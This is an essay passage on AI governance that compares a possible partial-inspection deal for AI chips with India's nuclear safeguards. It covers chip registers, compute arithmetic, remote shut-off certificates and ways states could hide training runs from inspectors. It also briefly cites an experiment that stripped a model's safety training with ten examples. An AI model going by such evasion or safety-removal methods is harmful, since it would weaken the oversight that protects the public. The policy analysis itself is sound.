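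The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and several allies have joined in. These export controls have come before any AI treaty, whereas most of the nuclear suppliers' rules came after the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country could therefore lose access to chips under rules it was never asked to sign.

### India's position

Nobody has offered India an AI inspection treaty to accept or refuse. Its diplomacy so far suggests that it wants to take part in international talks on AI. In February 2026 it hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, part of a series of international meetings that began at Bletchley in Britain. Belfield expects these summits to lead to common safety standards, so hosting one gives a country some chance to shape them.

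India, long excluded by the nuclear suppliers, has also joined Pax Silica, an American-led pact on supply chains for chips and other technology. Its dependence on imported chips gives it a clear motive. According to figures from the research group Epoch AI, cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters and China has about 15 per cent. All other countries, including India, share roughly a tenth.

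India has been more guarded about military uses. It abstained on UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, which deals with AI in the command of nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed state has reasons of its own to avoid commitments on that subject, so the abstention is weak evidence of whether India would admit inspectors to a commercial data centre.

The old argument about two classes of state already appears in the debate on AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, reports the criticism that chip controls run by a club of advanced states would deepen global divisions, as critics say the nuclear rules did. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that most countries cannot train advanced models and depend on ones they can download and adapt, so restricting those models would leave them reliant on a few foreign cloud companies.

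Other writers reject the comparison altogether. According to Hatz, they point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, that private companies do most of the research, and that experts disagree about the danger. These are good reasons not to copy a nuclear treaty, but they are weaker answers to the complaint about fairness, since a country may have more cause to resent losing a general technology than losing a weapon.

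### A list chosen by the state

Suppose an outside country refuses the leaders' treaty but offers to open some of its data centres to inspection in return for chips. Neither proposal contains such an arrangement, so the details below are inferences from the Indian case.

The country would send an inspection agency a list of the sites it had decided to open, as India does. It would presumably leave out the computers of its armed forces and intelligence services, and perhaps a national AI laboratory. Scher and colleagues also see the need to protect such sites, but their draft would still require them to be declared and monitored, with more automatic equipment and fewer foreign visitors. That seems a better compromise than leaving them off the list, provided that the equipment works.

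The draft treaty also offers a precedent for inspection without membership. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but would have difficulty signing a treaty led by China. It is in a similar position over the NPT, and the IAEA inspects its nuclear facilities under an agreement that includes the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest doing the same for AI, so that Taiwan would accept the members' inspections without joining. This precedent does not show that a non-member can safely choose which sites are inspected.

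They are sceptical of any scheme in which states choose which chips to submit for inspection, because China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding some.

### A worked example with 100,000 chips

Imagine that the outside country has 100,000 H100-class chips. It lists 70,000 for inspection and keeps 30,000 off the list. The draft treaty rates an H100 at 989 trillion operations a second. In practice, training uses only part of that speed, say 40 per cent. In 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, the unlisted chips could perform

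30,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 9.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

This is about 92 times the draft treaty's limit for a single training run. The unlisted chips would reach 10²² operations, the level at which inspectors must approve a run, in about 14 minutes, and 10²⁴, the level at which runs are banned, in 23 hours. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the country could do more than four training runs of that size.

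Listing more chips helps less than one might expect:

| Chips left off the list | Share listed | Operations in 90 days | Time to reach 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 70% | 9.2 × 10²⁵ | 23 hours |
| 10,000 | 90% | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 99% | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 29 days |
| 325 | 99.7% | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 90 days |

If the country left more than about 325 of its chips unlisted, it could use them to break the limit within three months. Given a year, it would need only about 80.

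Inspectors with good methods could still correctly confirm that nobody had used the 70,000 chips at the listed sites for a forbidden run. Their finding would resemble the IAEA's annual conclusion about India. But a limit on training applies to the whole country, so one large run at an unlisted site would break it.

The inspected chips could even make a forbidden training run easier. The country could move its ordinary commercial services onto them and free its unlisted chips for training, just as imported uranium can free Indian uranium for other uses.

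The result depends heavily on the limit. According to Belfield, several governments were converging in 2024 on 10²⁶ operations as the level for extra scrutiny. The 30,000 unlisted chips would need 97 days to perform that many. With such a high limit, a partial list could come close to verifying a national ceiling, at least for short runs. But Scher and colleagues deliberately chose a low limit, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

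A fixed limit also becomes less effective over time. Scher and colleagues report that better methods have been cutting the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third of the previous year's level. After three years at that rate, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations would take about 4 × 10²², and 12 unlisted chips could do the work of 325. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has not fallen nearly as fast. The draft treaty therefore also bans research into more efficient training, but a country that had only agreed to open some data centres would not be bound by that ban.

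### Following chips, and the models they produce

India's agreement covers imported nuclear material wherever it goes, and the plutonium made from it. The rule on imported material would transfer well to AI. A supplier could sell chips on condition that each one stayed at an inspected site for life, whatever the buyer did with chips from elsewhere.

In some ways chips are easier to follow than uranium, which the IAEA does not track by origin. A chip can carry its own identity number from the factory to the scrapyard. Under the draft treaty, members would register their chips, update the register at least every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any. Belfield thinks a basic register would need reports from only six companies. Whoever last signed for a missing chip would be responsible for it.

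Chips might also confirm their own location. A trusted computer sends a coded challenge and times the reply. A reply from a chip smuggled from Europe to China would take slightly longer, and this timing is harder to fake than a satellite position.

The second half of the idea works poorly for AI. The equivalent of plutonium would be a trained model, and the matching rule would require inspection of every model trained on supplied chips and every model derived from those. Nuclear accounting works because material cannot be in two places at once. But copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inspector who checks the listed site will find nothing missing.

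The copy could then go to the unlisted chips for further training. The draft treaty bans more than 10²³ operations of such training on older models, and 30,000 chips would reach that limit in about two and a half hours. Some harmful changes need far less training. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents.

Belfield argues that inspectors should concentrate on the training run because, although a finished model is only data, producing it takes a great deal of expensive equipment and electricity. This partly answers the objection that AI is intangible, and it is sound advice for inspected sites. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would review the code and data before a run began and could ask for saved copies of the model during it. They would at least know what the country had made at those sites, though not what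 it did with the model afterwards.

A country can also obtain a strong model without training one. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of a model that it claimed could rival leading American systems, despite American export controls. Anyone with suitable computers could download it for free, whereas uranium suppliers have never had to compete with freely available plutonium.

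### Access in return for inspection

India accepted inspectors because it needed uranium, and it has kept listing new reactors for the same reason. Belfield points out that new generations of chips make older ones uncompetitive within a few years. A country that wanted to stay near the front would therefore have to keep buying chips, even though they are not used up like fuel. These repeated purchases would give its suppliers regular chances to ask whether the inspections were going well.

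Chip suppliers could also be in a stronger position than nuclear suppliers. By Belfield's count, 6 to 59 manufacturers make each item on the NSG's dual-use list, while one to three companies control many steps in making advanced chips. But the number of companies matters less than whether their governments agree, and in 2008 the NSG's members were divided over what to ask of India.

China is the most likely source of such a split. Scher and colleagues note that it has its own emerging chip industry. Under their proposed treaty, China would be one of the two leaders, and an outsider would have almost nowhere else to buy chips. China would probably be outside Belfield's alliance, however, and could sell chips to any country the alliance had turned away, much as it sold reactors to Pakistan. Its chips might be worse or scarce, but they could still be good enough for a country that objected to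 inspection on principle.

The leaders could offer the use of chips instead of the chips themselves. Under the draft treaty, even non-members could rent computing power in member countries, where inspectors would already be watching, though the members could withdraw this too. Renting is much safer for the suppliers, because they can see large jobs and stop them. But it is the least secure form of access for the customer, because its data passes through foreign companies and a policy change by one foreign government could cut off its hospitals and banks as well as its laboratories. A government that remembered Tarapur would probably insist on having the chips on its own soil.

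Access to finished models is an even more limited offer. It might satisfy a country that mainly wanted good services in its own languages, but it would do little for one that wanted to build its own models. That ambition is the one most likely to keep a country out of the leaders' treaty.

### Exit and supply cut-off

Under its safeguards agreement, India cannot withdraw a listed reactor from inspection while the reactor remains usable. The draft AI treaty lets members leave on 12 months' notice, but they must first hand over or disable their chip-making equipment and every group of chips above the 16-chip threshold. A country that leaves remains exposed to sabotage or attack if others find evidence of a superintelligence project. The United States would owe India compensation if it took back reactors and fuel, but the draft treaty's exit article does not mention compensation.

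A milder rule would make sense for an outsider with a partial list. The country could stop buying chips at any time, but those it had already received would stay under inspection until they were scrapped. Since chips age quickly, this would bind the country for years instead of decades. The rule might therefore be easier to accept than India's open-ended commitment, and the suppliers would lose little by it.

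A cut-off could be much more abrupt with chips than with uranium, because a loaded reactor keeps running after its supplier stops deliveries. Belfield describes chips that slow down or stop unless an electronic certificate is regularly renewed. A supplier could use this against smugglers, or to shut down a customer's whole AI industry over an unrelated quarrel. India could plan a fuel reserve against a cut-off, but a stockpile of chips would be out of date before the customer needed it.

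An outsider would therefore want firmer promises than India got. The agreement could, for example, require suppliers to keep renewing certificates as long as the inspection agency reported no violation, so that no single government could switch off the chips. It should also state what the buyer may do if deliveries stop, which India's agreement left vague with the phrase "corrective measures".

For now the danger is mostly theoretical. Ansari reports estimates that the more ambitious built-in controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. Until then, suppliers can refuse new deliveries but can do little about chips already installed.

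### Moving work and invisible training

Used reactor fuel is hard to move, so it tends to stay where inspectors last saw it, but computing work can move to another building as fast as the network allows. If inspectors announced a visit to a listed data centre, its operators could pause a forbidden job, continue it at an unlisted site and show the inspectors a permitted one.

They could also divide one training run among several sites. The draft treaty treats chips as a single group if they are linked by fast connections or work on the same job, and it restricts research into training across scattered sites. Those rules assume that inspectors can ask about every site. When the state picks the sites, half of a divided run could take place in a building that inspectors aren't allowed to enter. An agreement on a partial list would have to forbid sharing work between listed and unlisted chips,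 and inspectors would need to monitor the network connections to check this.

Nuclear inspectors also have the advantage that radioactive material leaves traces, which they can pick up on a cloth or, after a test explosion, in the air on another continent. A chip training a forbidden model gives off heat like any other chip. Ansari writes that infrared images and electricity use can help reveal a large undeclared data centre. But power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and he found no published study of how often such readings would raise a false alarm.

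Monitoring works better inside a cooperative data centre. Software that combines data on power use, network traffic and chip activity has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators trying to disguise their work. Ansari reviewed 20 hardware methods and found that those a treaty would need most, such as tamper-proof counters on the chips, were the least developed.

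Foreign governments would still know something about the unlisted sites. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find a data centre with about 10,000 H100-class chips, but are unsure about one with 1,000 and expect difficulty with fewer than 100. Intelligence services would probably find the 30,000 unlisted chips in the example if they were all at one site, but might miss them if they were split among thirty. Analysts who knew roughly how many chips there were could calculate the most computing the chips could do, as others estimate India's plutonium from the size of its reactors, but they could not tell what the chips had actually been used for.

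### Partial inspection or none

The value of a partial list depends first on what the leaders fear. Inspecting 70 per cent of a country's chips could remove a good part of the danger if they mainly fear careless or criminal use of AI by companies and their customers, but it would achieve very little if they mainly fear a single training run that ends in disaster. Scher and colleagues see such a training run as the main danger, and so they reject voluntary schemes. The NPT's members could tolerate a few nuclear-armed states outside the treaty because one more arsenal, though dangerous, did not end the world.

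However, the alternative to partial inspection is unlikely to be full inspection. A country that refuses the leaders' terms may buy from smugglers. According to US Department of Justice figures that Gomes quotes, one network smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. He argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push activity out of sight, while monitored and affordable access would keep more of it visible. He accepts that this would not stop those determined to evade oversight. His argument is therefore strongest for ordinary companies and weakest for a secret state project, which a government would leave off its list.

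Partial inspection can help reveal roughly how many AI chips a country outside the leading group keeps uninspected, a benefit it has largely lacked for nuclear material in India. If the country makes no advanced chips of its own, suppliers' sales records show roughly how many it has bought. If it has bought about 100,000 and inspectors count 70,000, the leading group knows that about 30,000 are elsewhere. India mines its own uranium, so other countries can't make the same calculation with much confidence. Smuggled or domestically made chips would make the estimate less reliable, which is a reason to agree on the inspection list while the country still imports nearly all its chips.

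The leaders could use that figure to fix the Indian model's worst defect, the lack of any limit on uninspected work. They could let the country choose which sites to keep closed but cap the number of chips inside them, and stop deliveries if it exceeded the cap. A cap of 1,000 chips would lengthen a forbidden run from a day to a month, giving others more time to notice, although, as the table shows, it would not guarantee compliance with a limit of 10²⁴ operations.

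Without some ceiling, a partial list could do harm. The country would receive more computing power, its government could cite favourable inspection reports, and the closed sites could grow without limit.

### Open criteria and equal duties

If the leaders make room for a partial list, they will have to decide whether to write the terms for one favoured country or for any that qualifies. India's waiver named only India, and disputes over Pakistan followed. Open criteria for AI could require a state to register every imported chip, stay within the ceiling on closed sites, prevent re-export and report serious accidents. A country could meet all of these through its future conduct. Its eligibility would not depend on how many chips it had owned by a certain date, because such a test would repeat the NPT's 1967 cut-off and encourage a rush to buy.

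Belfield's plan is already close to this, because a state that fails the test can correct its behaviour and apply again. The draft treaty is open to new members, but it has no criteria for joining the Executive Council. Scher and colleagues expect governments to settle that by bargaining strength. This is probably realistic, but it gives an ambitious country a reason to build up its computing power before it negotiates.

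Equal duties for the leaders would matter at least as much to a country with India's history. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies a test from political philosophy under which people are free from domination only if they can challenge, review and override decisions that affect them. Ordinary members of the draft treaty could raise a complaint and ask the Council for help, but they could not override a decision by Washington and Beijing. The draft would come closer to meeting this test if it gave other regions seats on the Council, required inspectors from third countries at American and Chinese sites, and barred members from voting on inspections of themselves.

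Scher and colleagues kept the Council small so that it could react quickly, and every new member with a veto would slow it down. Seats without a veto would avoid this but would be less valuable to the countries that got them. The leaders might also refuse, as the Soviet Union refused inspections of its civilian reactors in the 1960s. But they have an interest in appearing fair. Hatz describes a study by Boudreaux and colleagues of the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and Boudreaux and colleagues warn that rivals will see an AI agreement the same way if it locks in one country's lead.

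Even equal rules might not satisfy countries outside the leading group. India refused to sign the CTBT, which bans nuclear tests for everyone, partly because other countries had already done their testing. An AI agreement that took effect just after the leaders had trained their most powerful models would give other countries the same reason to refuse. The leaders could reduce the grievance by giving those countries supervised access to the models. Handing over the weights would settle it more completely, but would also spread the abilities the agreement was meant to contain.
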